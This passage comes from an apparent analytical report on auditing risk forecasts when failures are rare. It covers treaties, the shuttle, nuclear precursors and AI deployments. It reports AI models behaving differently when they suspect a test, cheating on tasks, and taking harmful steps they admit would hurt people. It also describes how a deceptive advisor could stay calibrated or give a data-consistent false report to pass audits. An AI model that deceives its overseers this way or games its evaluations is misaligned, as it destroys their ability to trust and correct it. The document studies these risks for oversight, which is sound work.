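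An auditor can respond to such changes by using only recent data, but this leaves less data to work with. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the shuttle's main engines. A mission needs roughly 500 seconds from each engine, so the average was about one failure per 31 missions per engine. But 13 of the 16 failures came in the first half of the period, and the second half alone gives a rate of one per 83. Since engineers had apparently fixed many of the faults, Feynman guessed that new surprises would occur about once in 500 missions per engine, and he counted the known unsolved problems separately. His guess relied on engineering judgment about the repairs, which cannot be derived from a count of failures.

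The pooled test still works when risks change, if the forecaster changes its forecasts to match. An advisor that gave 10% for the early flights and 1% for the later ones would have predicted 3.6 losses, and the actual count of two is well within chance of that. An advisor that gave 1% throughout would have predicted 1.35 losses and would also pass.

### Treaties

People can disagree about whether a treaty succeeded. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 and had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it by 1991. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. An auditor would have recorded a success in 1991 but could have recorded a failure in 2019. If success means preventing a war, the auditor would have to know what would have happened without the treaty.

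The advisor's forecast can be scored only if it names an event and a date, such as "neither party will withdraw within 20 years". Professional analysts often don't meet this standard. In the Canadian record, about 16% of the unconditional forecasts used words too vague to be given a number. Of those with numbers, about 20% had ambiguous outcomes, mostly because the analyst had not defined the event sharply enough. When Mandel and Barnes included the ambiguous cases with partial scores, the average Brier score worsened only from 0.074 to 0.090. An ambiguous outcome has little effect in a record of 1,514 forecasts, but in a record of four treaties it makes up a quarter of the evidence.

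Setting a date for a forecast can bias the record, because the auditor learns that a treaty has collapsed as soon as it happens but learns that one has held only when its term ends. Suppose an advisor correctly gives each of 40 treaties a 20% risk of collapse within 20 years, with the risk spread evenly over that period. Twenty were signed 20 years ago, and four of those have collapsed. The other twenty were signed ten years ago, and two have collapsed. If the auditor counts every treaty with a known outcome, she finds six collapses in 22, or 27%, and wrongly concludes that the advisor understates the risk.

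Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this effect in data from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Of 2,018 questions with known outcomes, 35 had resolved before their scheduled date and would otherwise still have been open. Including those 35 (only 1.7% of the total) raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts. The remedy is to leave out every forecast whose scheduled date has not yet arrived, even if its outcome is known. In the example, this leaves four collapses in 20, which is the correct rate. But the auditor must ignore two real collapses and wait another ten years for the rest of her data.

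Asking for a separate probability for each year is better, and Lehmann also recommends it. The auditor can then check a forecast every year, and the martingale argument allows her to add up the yearly gaps even though they concern the same treaty. She gets results sooner but still sees few failures. At a risk of 1% a year for each treaty, the expected number of collapses among four treaties over five years is 0.2.

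Late outcomes can also distort the forecasts themselves. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a forecaster who is paid when the event happens and prefers earlier payment. Early events then carry extra weight, which rewards exaggeration just as weighting failures more heavily does. Suppose a treaty has a 20% chance of collapse, with half of that chance falling early, and an early reward is worth 50% more. A collapse then counts on average 1.25 times as much as a treaty that holds, and the best answer under the Brier score is about 24%. The same incentive would lower a forecast that the treaty will hold. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in tournament data that human forecasters respond to this incentive.

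### AI deployments

AI developers release models more often than states sign treaties, but still too seldom for an audit. OpenAI released roughly ten major language models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or about four a year. At that rate, it would take 65 years to collect the 260 comparable outcomes needed to tell a 6% risk of serious failure from a stated 3%. Detecting a 10% risk behind a stated 1% takes 29 outcomes, or about seven years. Ten developers who pooled their records could collect 260 outcomes in six and a half years, but they would have to treat one another's models and safeguards as comparable. Even a single developer's models differ from one release to the next in ability and number of users.

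Many risk assessments give the auditor no number. If a developer only calls the risk from a release "low", no outcome can contradict it. Suppose it rates five releases "low" and one of them fails seriously. If "low" meant a 1% risk, the chance of at least one failure in five was 4.9%, and the auditor could narrowly reject the rating at the 5% level. If it meant 10%, the chance was 41%, and the failure would be unsurprising.

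Readers also fill in their own numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put the odds of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as encouraging. An organisation can define its terms beforehand, as US intelligence agencies have done. Some officials in Friedman's surveys answered from such a list, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Their overconfidence could be measured only because the list had given the phrase a definite place on a scale.

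### Decisions that nobody carried out

If the advisor warns of a 40% risk and the developer cancels the release, no one can ever check the forecast, because it was about what would happen if the release went ahead. If the developer instead adds safeguards because of the warning and the release goes well, that outcome doesn't test the forecast either, because the advisor judged the plan without those safeguards.

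These gaps would do little harm to the rest of the record if they depended only on what the advisor knew. Under the martingale argument, the auditor may leave out any cases, as long as she chooses them using only information the forecaster had at the time. A committee that automatically refuses everything above a stated risk of 5% meets this condition, so its record is a fair test of the forecasts of 5% or less.

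Committees usually know things that the advisor doesn't, and that breaks the condition. Suppose the advisor gives each of 100 proposals a 3% risk of failure. Ten really have a 30% risk and the other ninety have 1%, so the average is 3.9%. The committee recognises eight of the ten dangerous proposals and refuses them. The average risk among the 92 that go ahead is 1.6%, so the committee's good judgment makes the advisor appear to have overstated the risk by almost a factor of two, when it actually understated it. If the committee then decides it can rely on the advisor and stops looking for dangerous proposals itself, the failure rate will more than double.

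Refusals also hide an advisor's excessive caution. If it estimates a 40% risk for proposals whose real risk is 2%, the committee will turn them all down, and the record will contain no outcomes to show that the estimates were too high.

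## Whether honesty on routine decisions predicts honesty on grave ones

An auditor could tolerate most of these gaps if the advisor erred in the same way regardless of the stakes, because its 10,000 routine forecasts would then also be evidence about the thirteenth grave decision. But its errors may depend on the stakes. Grave decisions may be harder, or the advisor may have aims of its own and consider lying worthwhile only on them, and its routine record would look the same in either case.

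### Two advisors with almost the same record

Suppose the advisor correctly gave 1,000 routine cases a 3% risk of failure, and also gave 3% to all twelve grave decisions. An honest and competent advisor would be right about the grave decisions too, but suppose their true risk was 30% if the advisor was biased towards going ahead.

| | Honest advisor | Biased advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected in 1,000 routine cases | 30 | 30 |
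| Failures expected in 12 grave cases | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Failure rate expected over all 1,012 | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Chance that a pooled audit rejects the 3% | about 5% | about 15% |

The bias adds about three failures to a count that typically varies by more than five through chance. Over all 10,012 forecasts, it changes the expected calibration error (ECE) by at most about 0.0003.

Checking the twelve grave decisions separately from the routine ones works much better. Two failures are enough to reject the forecast risk of 3%, and if the true risk is 30%, at least two will occur 91% of the time. But the auditor can reject the forecast only after the failures have happened, and an advisor with its own aims could mislead on only some grave decisions. If its first false forecast is the thirteenth, the first twelve outcomes will show no sign of it.

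### Random spot checks

Finding out what happened in a case can take a long investigation, so an auditor may look closely at only a random sample. A 5% sample of the advisor's record has about 500 cases and includes, on average, 0.6 grave decisions.

| Grave decisions in the sample | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| One | 34% |
| Two | 10% |
| Three or more | 2% |

The auditor needs nine comparable outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that a stated risk of 3% is really 30%. The chance that a random 5% sample includes nine of the twelve grave decisions is about one in three billion. Her chance of finding even two failed grave decisions is only 1.3%. For an 80% chance of including nine grave decisions, the sample would have to cover about 80% of the record, or 8,000 investigations.

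Random checks suit errors that are spread throughout a record. An auditor who suspects that errors depend on the stakes should choose cases by their stakes instead. If a record contains twelve grave decisions, for example, the auditor can cover all of them with twelve investigations.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

Even with better sampling, the auditor would still rely on a test, and a forecaster may know how the test works. A 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra, whose bound Dagan and colleagues later improved, implies that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass a calibration test in the long run.

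The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that no test on a finite record can reliably catch forecasters who know nothing about the events without also failing honest experts. Suppose a test uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, and has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities. Then some forecasting strategy that uses no knowledge of the events also has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes are.

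The proof treats the test as a game in which Nature chooses the probabilities of the outcomes and the forecaster chooses its forecasts, winning if it passes. A forecaster that knew Nature's probabilities could state them and win at least 95% of the time. The minimax theorem implies that a player who doesn't know the opponent's randomised strategy can still guarantee the same chance of winning by playing its own best randomised strategy. So a single strategy wins at least 95% of the time, whatever Nature chooses.

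The simplest case is a record with one forecast. If the test rejects only forecasters who gave the actual outcome a probability of 5% or less, anyone who says 50% is certain to pass.

In 2008 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to records with no fixed end, for every test whose verdict on a given date depends only on forecasts for events up to that date. They also showed that a forecaster who knows nothing can't pass some other tests. Those tests use predictions that depend on data nobody has yet observed, such as what the forecaster would say about 2030 after each possible course of events up to then, so an auditor who collects one forecast at a time cannot run them.

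Passing a calibration audit does not show that an advisor reported what it knew, because a knowledgeable advisor can give the same estimates as an ignorant one. Suppose an advisor knows that half of a set of treaties have a 1% risk of failure and the other half have a 5% risk. If it states 3% for all of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but a committee that accepts risks of up to 4% will sign the riskier half too.

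To be sure of passing a test whatever happens, such an advisor has to give the forecasts that keep its record good enough, and those may not be the forecasts that get a treaty signed. It therefore can't count on passing while steering every decision. Each forecast it distorts for its own purposes uses up some of the test's tolerance for error. A pooled audit can tolerate twelve distorted forecasts, but that doesn't depend on these theorems. The theorems show only that a good record can't rule out ignorance or dishonesty, not that any particular advisor with a good record is likely to be ignorant or dishonest.

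### A false report that agrees with the data

An auditor might try to limit deception by checking the advisor's claims against facts she already knows. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) examines how much protection this gives. In its main example, a designer knows from past data that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Her payoff is 1 for each patient she treats successfully, -1 for each she treats unsuccessfully, and 0 for each she leaves untreated.

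The designer gives an AI one more attribute of the patients, which splits them into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the treatment's success depends on that attribute. She rejects any answer that contradicts the overall success rate of 40%. Otherwise she believes the answer and treats each group in which the treatment reportedly works at least half the time.

Suppose the treatment works for everyone in the smaller group, which is 40% of the population, and for nobody in the larger one. An aligned AI reports this, and her average payoff is 0.4. A misaligned AI reports that the treatment works for two thirds of the larger group and for nobody in the smaller. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the true overall success rate, so the report passes her check. She treats the larger group, none of them benefit, and her average payoff is −0.6. Without the AI she would have treated nobody and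 got 0.

The check fails because it determines how many patients benefit but not which ones. Calibration has the same weakness, since a calibrated advisor can still hide which cases are dangerous.

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to reveal only attributes that pick out rare groups, which limits how many patients the AI can affect. If 30% of patients need a treatment and the designer will accept treating at most 10% of patients wrongly, she should reveal an attribute that isolates no more than 10%. The AI can't get her to treat the other 90%, because even if that group included every patient who needs treatment, they would make up only a third of it.

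When the overall rate is closer to one half, the AI has more room to mislead. For the first example, the best choices are:

| What the designer reveals | Worst payoff | Best payoff | Best choice if her weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| An attribute isolating just under 20% of patients | −0.2 | 0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| The attribute that splits them 40/60 | −0.6 | 0.4 | below 1/3 |

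The 20% limit comes from the same reasoning as before. Even if all the patients who benefit were in the remaining 80%, they would make up just under half of it, so the designer would still leave that group untreated. One can read her weight on the worst case as her probability that the AI is misaligned, although the worst case also assumes that the attribute is as open to misuse as possible.

To adapt this advice to the advisor, the limit should apply to the share of the stakes rather than the share of cases. Limiting the share of patients works because each patient counts equally. But if each grave decision weighs as much as 10,000 routine ones, the twelve grave decisions make up 0.12% of the cases and 92% of the stakes, so letting the advisor influence only a rare group of cases could expose nearly all of the stakes.

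Fudenberg and Liang also assume a single decision and an AI that is either fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed. An advisor that is helpful about delivery dates but misleading about treaties would be only partly aligned, a case they leave to later work.

They contrast their approach with a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues, in which the AI faces a mixture of real tasks and tests without learning which is which. If it has imperfect recall and there are enough tests, a misaligned AI either slips at some point or behaves well to avoid detection. An auditor could similarly make up for the shortage of grave decisions by testing the advisor on imaginary treaties and launches, but this would help only if the advisor treated them as it treats real ones.

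### How models behave when they suspect a test

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

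A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic therefore has a judge model check readings of the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test shaped a specific choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the judge found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes the model look too safe or too dangerous.

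OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar real use. All six did worse in the test, which is less expected than the reverse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gaps at 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' reasoning included the claim that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones.

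Results depended more on the purpose a model attributed to the test. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that it measured respect for warnings, but only 23% of the time when they inferred that it measured resistance to malicious instructions, which made a genuine warning look like a trick. In a follow-up experiment, telling models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective moved their results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, a model might handle a real treaty well and a staged one badly, or the reverse.

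Other results fit the more familiar worry that models behave better under observation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they tended to cheat. Telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic also reported in 2025 that suppressing signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model more likely to misbehave in some cases.

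A model's answers can also be a poor guide to its actions. After an Anthropic model targeted real people during a security test in July 2026, AISI researchers put seven models in simulations of that situation (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Six of them often went ahead with a harmful step in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, just three models showed a clear gap between words and actions.

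The seventh model behaved better, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested, which generally led models to hold back. They left a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often for the result to be trusted. For an audit of the advisor, the gap between answers and actions is at least as worrying as test awareness. A long record of sound answers to short questions might not predict what the advisor would do or recommend during a long, difficult task.

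### Reasons to expect honesty to carry over

Many models seem to behave much the same whether or not they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five of 25 models complied with requests noticeably more often in one setting than the other. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added statements of test awareness to the reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. The second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model can recognise a test without its reasoning mentioning it, so removing the statement may not remove the recognition.

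Friedman's surveys and the Canadian intelligence record also suggest that people's forecasting habits carry over between subjects and between minor and important questions. If an AI advisor's errors come from similar habits of judgement, its record on routine decisions is evidence of how well calibrated its advice on treaties will be.

How much routine outcomes should change the committee's confidence in the advisor on grave decisions depends on what the committee believed beforehand. Suppose it starts with a 65% probability that the advisor is reliable throughout, 30% that it is unreliable throughout, and 5% that it is unreliable only on grave decisions. The 10,000 routine outcomes nearly eliminate the second possibility. The other two keep their ratio of 65 to 5, so the outcomes justify raising the probability that the advisor is reliable on grave decisions from 65% to 93%. Further routine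 outcomes would not reduce the remaining 7%, because they are equally likely under both remaining possibilities.

The outcomes of grave decisions can lower the 7% probability that the advisor is unreliable on them. If the advisor gave each of the twelve grave decisions a 3% risk of failure and none failed, the probability falls to about 0.2%, assuming the true risk would be 30% for each decision if the advisor were unreliable. If the true risk would be only 10%, the probability falls to about 3%. These outcomes do not lower the probability that the advisor would mislead the committee only about the thirteenth decision.

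Bad behaviour on small matters is stronger evidence about how a model will act on grave ones than good behaviour is. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes its view that such cheating is a sign of worse problems when the stakes are higher. The rates were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Fable 5.2, and 10% or more for several others. A high rate is a good reason not to trust a model's advice on a decision such as whether to sign a treaty. Although a low rate removes that reason, an advisor that misbehaves only when much is at stake would also score well.

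An auditor can learn more by looking for a trend within the routine record. Suppose the stakes of the 10,000 cases range from $1,000 to $10 million, with equal numbers in each tenfold range, and the stated risks are around 10%. She plots the gap between outcome and forecast against the number of digits in the stake and fits a straight line. She can estimate the slope to within about half a percentage point per tenfold increase in stakes, at 95% confidence. If she extends the line to a treaty worth $10 billion, its uncertainty is only about 2.6 points either way.

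If the advisor's error stays flat as stakes rise to $10 million, that is useful evidence about larger decisions, provided error changes steadily with the stakes. It might do so if larger decisions were gradually harder to predict. But deliberate deception could begin abruptly, and an advisor that misled its users only above $1 billion would show the same flat error up to $10 million. The routine record is therefore much better evidence against growing incompetence than against dishonesty.

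AISI interviewed 25 experts for the report it summarises in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* They disagreed about whether staged temptations give meaningful evidence, and about whether models trained to be honest and transparent stay that way in real use.

Consistent behaviour across many settings makes a hidden dependence on stakes less likely, especially when the settings differ in subject, length and apparent consequences. But it is evidence only about the model the auditor tested. Infobae, citing OpenAI's account, notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. In peralice's experiment, the effect of mentioning a test rose from 4 points to 27 after one update. If the advisor's developers replaced the underlying model between the twelfth grave decision and the thirteenth, the committee would need new evidence that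 the advisor behaves consistently.

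## What can stand in for missing outcomes

Engineers who run reactors and aircraft can't wait for disasters to test their risk estimates, so they use other evidence. An auditor of the advisor could do the same, and AI researchers have recently added more methods. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing outcomes, and some are much easier to check than others.

### Near misses

Most serious accidents require several things to go wrong. A precursor is an event in which only some of them do. *The fair reward problem* (2019), one of several works that argue for studying precursors, points out that where accidents are rare, their absence is a noisy measure of safety, and that a yes-or-no record ignores how close an event came to disaster. In 2011, for example, the earthquake and tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant also flooded its neighbour, Fukushima Daini.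 One of Daini's four external power lines survived, and its operators kept control. Daini is a prominent precursor that a list of accidents would omit.

To turn precursors into a risk estimate, an analyst gives each one a probability $c_i$ that it would have ended in disaster. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, use the approximation

$$\text{expected number of disasters} \approx \sum_i c_i,$$

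where the sum runs over the precursors that occurred. Dividing by the years of operation gives a rate.

Suppose the advisor splits its 3% risk of serious failure for each of the twelve grave decisions into a 30% chance of a precursor, meaning that something goes badly wrong along the way, and a 10% chance that a precursor leads to serious failure. The auditor now expects 3.6 precursors across the twelve decisions, compared with 0.36 failures. If she rejects the forecast at seven or more precursors, she wrongly rejects a correct forecast 3.9% of the time. If precursors actually occur in 60% of decisions, which doubles the risk to 6%, she detects the error 67% of the time, compared with 16% if she counts only failures. But she has to take the 10% figure on trust, because there are too few precursors to test it.

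The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a precursor programme since 1979. According to *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004), its main aim is to assess the risk from all operating plants together rather than from each one. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. A fault in a plant's equipment counts as a precursor only if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million.

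A count of 74 has a typical chance error of about 12%, but the risk estimate is much less precise, because two of the 74 events account for about 65% of the total risk. Both began when a plant lost its outside power supply. Even if those two carried equal risk and the other 72 split the rest evenly, the effective sample size would be only about 4.7, and the total risk would have a chance error of about 46%. Earlier years were even more lopsided. The NRC found 34 precursors for 1979, but the accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged the core, contributed essentially all of that year's total risk.

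Air traffic shows what happens when nobody has a good estimate of $c_i$. The radio station KBIA (2025) reports that between October 2021 and December 2024, Washington's Reagan National Airport had 944,179 commercial operations and 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. On January 29, 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there, killing all 67 people aboard.

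The 85 encounters amount to about 26 a year. If one in a thousand such encounters ended in a collision, the airport could expect a collision about every 38 years, or about every four years if one in a hundred did. We can't tell from the count alone which rate is right. The count also depends on how close the aircraft must be for an encounter to qualify. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gives 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet on two helicopter routes between January 2018 and February 2025, but only 348 within 500 feet.

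Still, the data were good enough to act on. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the aviation regulator's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and available data as part of the probable cause. It recommends an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database. An auditor of the advisor would likewise need to define a near miss for a treaty or an AI deployment before the events occur, or she could find as many or as few as she liked.

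### Forecasts in stages

A treaty may take twenty years to succeed or fail, but parts of the forecast can resolve much sooner. Suppose the advisor reaches its 3% by multiplying three estimates: a 30% chance that a serious dispute arises, a 50% chance that mediation then fails, and a 20% chance that a party then withdraws.

If the auditor estimates each probability $p_j$ from $n_j$ separate cases, the relative errors of the stages combine. Dividing the variance of each frequency by $p_j^2$ gives its relative variance. For small independent errors, the relative variance of the product is about

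$$\sum_j \frac{1-p_j}{n_j\,p_j}.$$

With 100 cases for each stage of the treaty, the typical error is 27% of the estimate. To do as well by counting failed treaties, the auditor would need about 440 complete cases. This advantage grows quickly as the risk gets smaller. If a disaster requires five independent safeguards to fail, each with a 10% chance, its probability is 1 in 100,000. Testing each safeguard 100 times gives a typical error of about 67% of the estimate. Matching that by counting disasters would take about 220,000 complete cases.

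The gain depends on finding extra cases for the later stages. If the auditor has only 100 treaties, and 30 of them lead to disputes, 15 to failed mediation and 3 to withdrawal, then the product of the three frequencies is 3 in 100, which she could have found by counting withdrawals. She needs disputes and mediations from outside the set of treaties, and has to assume that they work in the same way as those within it.

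Nuclear engineers apply this method on a huge scale in probabilistic safety analysis. They combine failure data on pumps, valves and generators into a probability of core damage. Wheatley and colleagues describe the analysis for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, which contains 21,730 basic events, including human errors, and takes up more than 10,000 pages.

Averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. If the true probability at each stage of the treaty is a fifth higher than stated, the true risk is 5.2%, not 3%. Shared causes can produce much larger errors. If a flood with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would disable all five safeguards at once, the risk of disaster is at least 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the figure obtained by multiplying the safeguards' separate failure probabilities.

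An auditor could try to catch such errors by testing the whole chain from its final output, but Wang shows that this can require a very large number of outcomes when each step builds on the last. If every step can double a small difference in its input, auditing a ten-step chain takes, in the worst case, about a thousand times as many outcomes as auditing a single step. Checking the steps separately requires fewer outcomes but doesn't test the links between them.

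### Replays and rare failures

Simulation lets an auditor create cases. Homendy describes simulations that replayed the Washington collision with a traffic display the airliner lacked, and they indicated that the display would have helped the pilots notice the conflict earlier. The replay is credible because engineers understand how aircraft move and how the display works. Nobody has an equally good model of how governments respond to a treaty. The auditor could instead give the advisor old treaties with the outcomes removed, but those outcomes may be in a language model's training data, and the model may behave differently if a case looks like a test.

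Simulation is more promising when the model's own behaviour is the risk, as in the five deployments. The difficulty is that a failure with a probability of one in a million hardly ever appears in a test. Importance sampling gets around this by making the failure common and then correcting for the change. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the original model produces output $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that an altered model does. The auditor draws N outputs from the altered model and calculates

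$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i),$$

where Φ is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. An output that the alteration made 500,000 times likelier counts as one 500,000th of a failure. If the altered model fails half the time, and every failure became likelier by the same factor, 1,000 runs give an estimate as precise as a billion runs of the original.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) creates the altered model by adjusting the original's weights. Training rewards changes that make the failure more likely, using a smooth score that can guide it even before any failure has occurred. It also penalises the altered model for departing from the original. Without that penalty, the model could end up failing in only one easy way. The method strengthens or relaxes the penalty according to how uneven the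 correction factors are.

To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues chose events whose probability they could work out in another way. Most were the appearance of a particular token, a word or piece of a word, in a short output. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. They added up the chances that the chosen token would first appear at each step, then averaged the totals over ordinary outputs. This gives the token's overall probability even if it never appears in those outputs. For the rarest events tested, these reference values had errors of about 1%. Direct counting would need about 100 billion runs to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

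For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Estimates this rough can distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not 3% from 6%.

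The larger of the two models tested has about 2.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A more basic problem is that real failures, such as an agent deleting a company's data, have no independently known probability to check an estimate against. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, with probabilities of one and nine in a million, and the altered model makes only the first more likely. Almost every batch of samples will then give an estimate of one in a million, a tenth of the true risk, with no sign of the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction factors they observe cannot rule out unseen paths to failure.

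Their method also measures only how a model's output varies by chance for a given prompt. It could estimate how often an AI system would take a destructive action in one situation, but not how often users will create that situation or whether a treaty will hold.

### Choosing which cases to test

Creating more cases helps a calibration audit only if somebody knows how they turn out. Wang proves that a second AI judging the advisor's probabilities cannot, in general, replace known outcomes. Suppose one advisor is perfectly calibrated and another has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.2, but both give the same forecasts and explanations. A judge that sees no outcomes must give them the same score, so its score is wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them. The argument doesn't apply to a judge that knows independently what happened, but only because that judge supplies the missing outcomes.

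When outcomes are available on request, choosing cases well can save a great deal of work. An auditor who can ask for cases at any stated probability can first find out where the advisor is too high and where it is too low. She can then add the gaps with their signs, so that chance errors cancel instead of inflating the ECE. Wang shows that the error in her estimate falls to the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{n}},$$

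where r is the model's error rate and n the number of outcomes. For a model that errs 5% of the time, estimating ECE to within 0.01 takes about 500 outcomes with the constant set to 1, compared with about 50,000 when cases arrive at random. In Wang's tests on the MMLU exam questions, 2,000 chosen answers gave errors of between 0.008 and 0.009 for three quite different models.

MMLU suits this method because its questions have known answers. The advisor's routine record might suit it too, if the auditor can look up outcomes as she needs them. But she can't create another treaty with a stated risk of 3%. Even if she could choose all twelve grave decisions herself, the formula with r at 3% would give an error of about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the risk she wants to check.

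### Smaller steps and a supervisor

A committee can also reduce the evidence a decision needs by splitting it into stages. Suppose a developer releases an AI system to 100,000 users before offering it to ten million. The first release produces 100,000 outcomes, and if none involves serious harm, the rule of three puts the rate of such harm below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the full release could still harm up to 300 people, and the developer learns little from the trial about dangers that appear only at scale, such as many copies of the system acting together. A trial also protects people only if the developer can withdraw the system before the harm spreads. Staging works when each step is small and the developer can learn from it before taking the next, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting.

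Another option is to let the advisor act alone on familiar cases and ask a trusted mentor about the rest. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this prevents irreparable harm. In each round, an agent either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Its payoff, which it never observes, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The goal is to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of getting through every round safely. This is a much stricter standard than an average, since an agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

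Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of rounds becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would always avoid one. For example, the possible situations might fall into 10,000 separate regions, with a coin flip deciding which of two actions is safe in each. An agent that has asked about only a few regions must guess in the others and will be wrong half the time. If a wrong action carries a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe on average, then about 500,000 wrong actions over a million rounds leave about a four in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe.

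The second theorem gives conditions under which asking the mentor works. The mentor's way of deciding must belong to a known class that a standard algorithm could learn. Using the mentor's answer from a similar case must also add risk at most in proportion to the distance between the two cases. The agent learns to imitate the mentor, asks at random now and then, and always asks when a case is far from any in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls to zero, and so does the total gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's.

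Grave decisions need this kind of guarantee, because it limits the total risk instead of the average. But the guarantee takes a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Halving that bound takes 64 times as many rounds when n is 1 and about four trillion times as many when n is 10. Over twelve decisions described by ten numbers, with the constant set to 1, the agent would ask a question in about eleven of them, so in practice the supervisor would be making the decisions.

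The agent is also only as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses where no such mentor exists. A committee considering the first treaty of its kind would have to establish the mentor's reliability without a track record, which is the same problem it already has with the advisor.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent with no mentor that can decline to act. Declining always gives a reward of 0, while acting can give at most 1 but has no limit on its losses. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar cases, and stops acting in any part of that region where the results look harmful. They prove that its average shortfall shrinks to zero when cases keep coming from the same source. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee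 this if every case is far from the familiar ones, because the agent then has no safe way to learn.

Postponing a launch may have a value close to 0, but refusing a treaty often does not, because an arms race may continue without it. A government that treats refusal as the safe choice has therefore made a forecast about what will happen if there is no treaty.

### Acting on a partly trusted forecast

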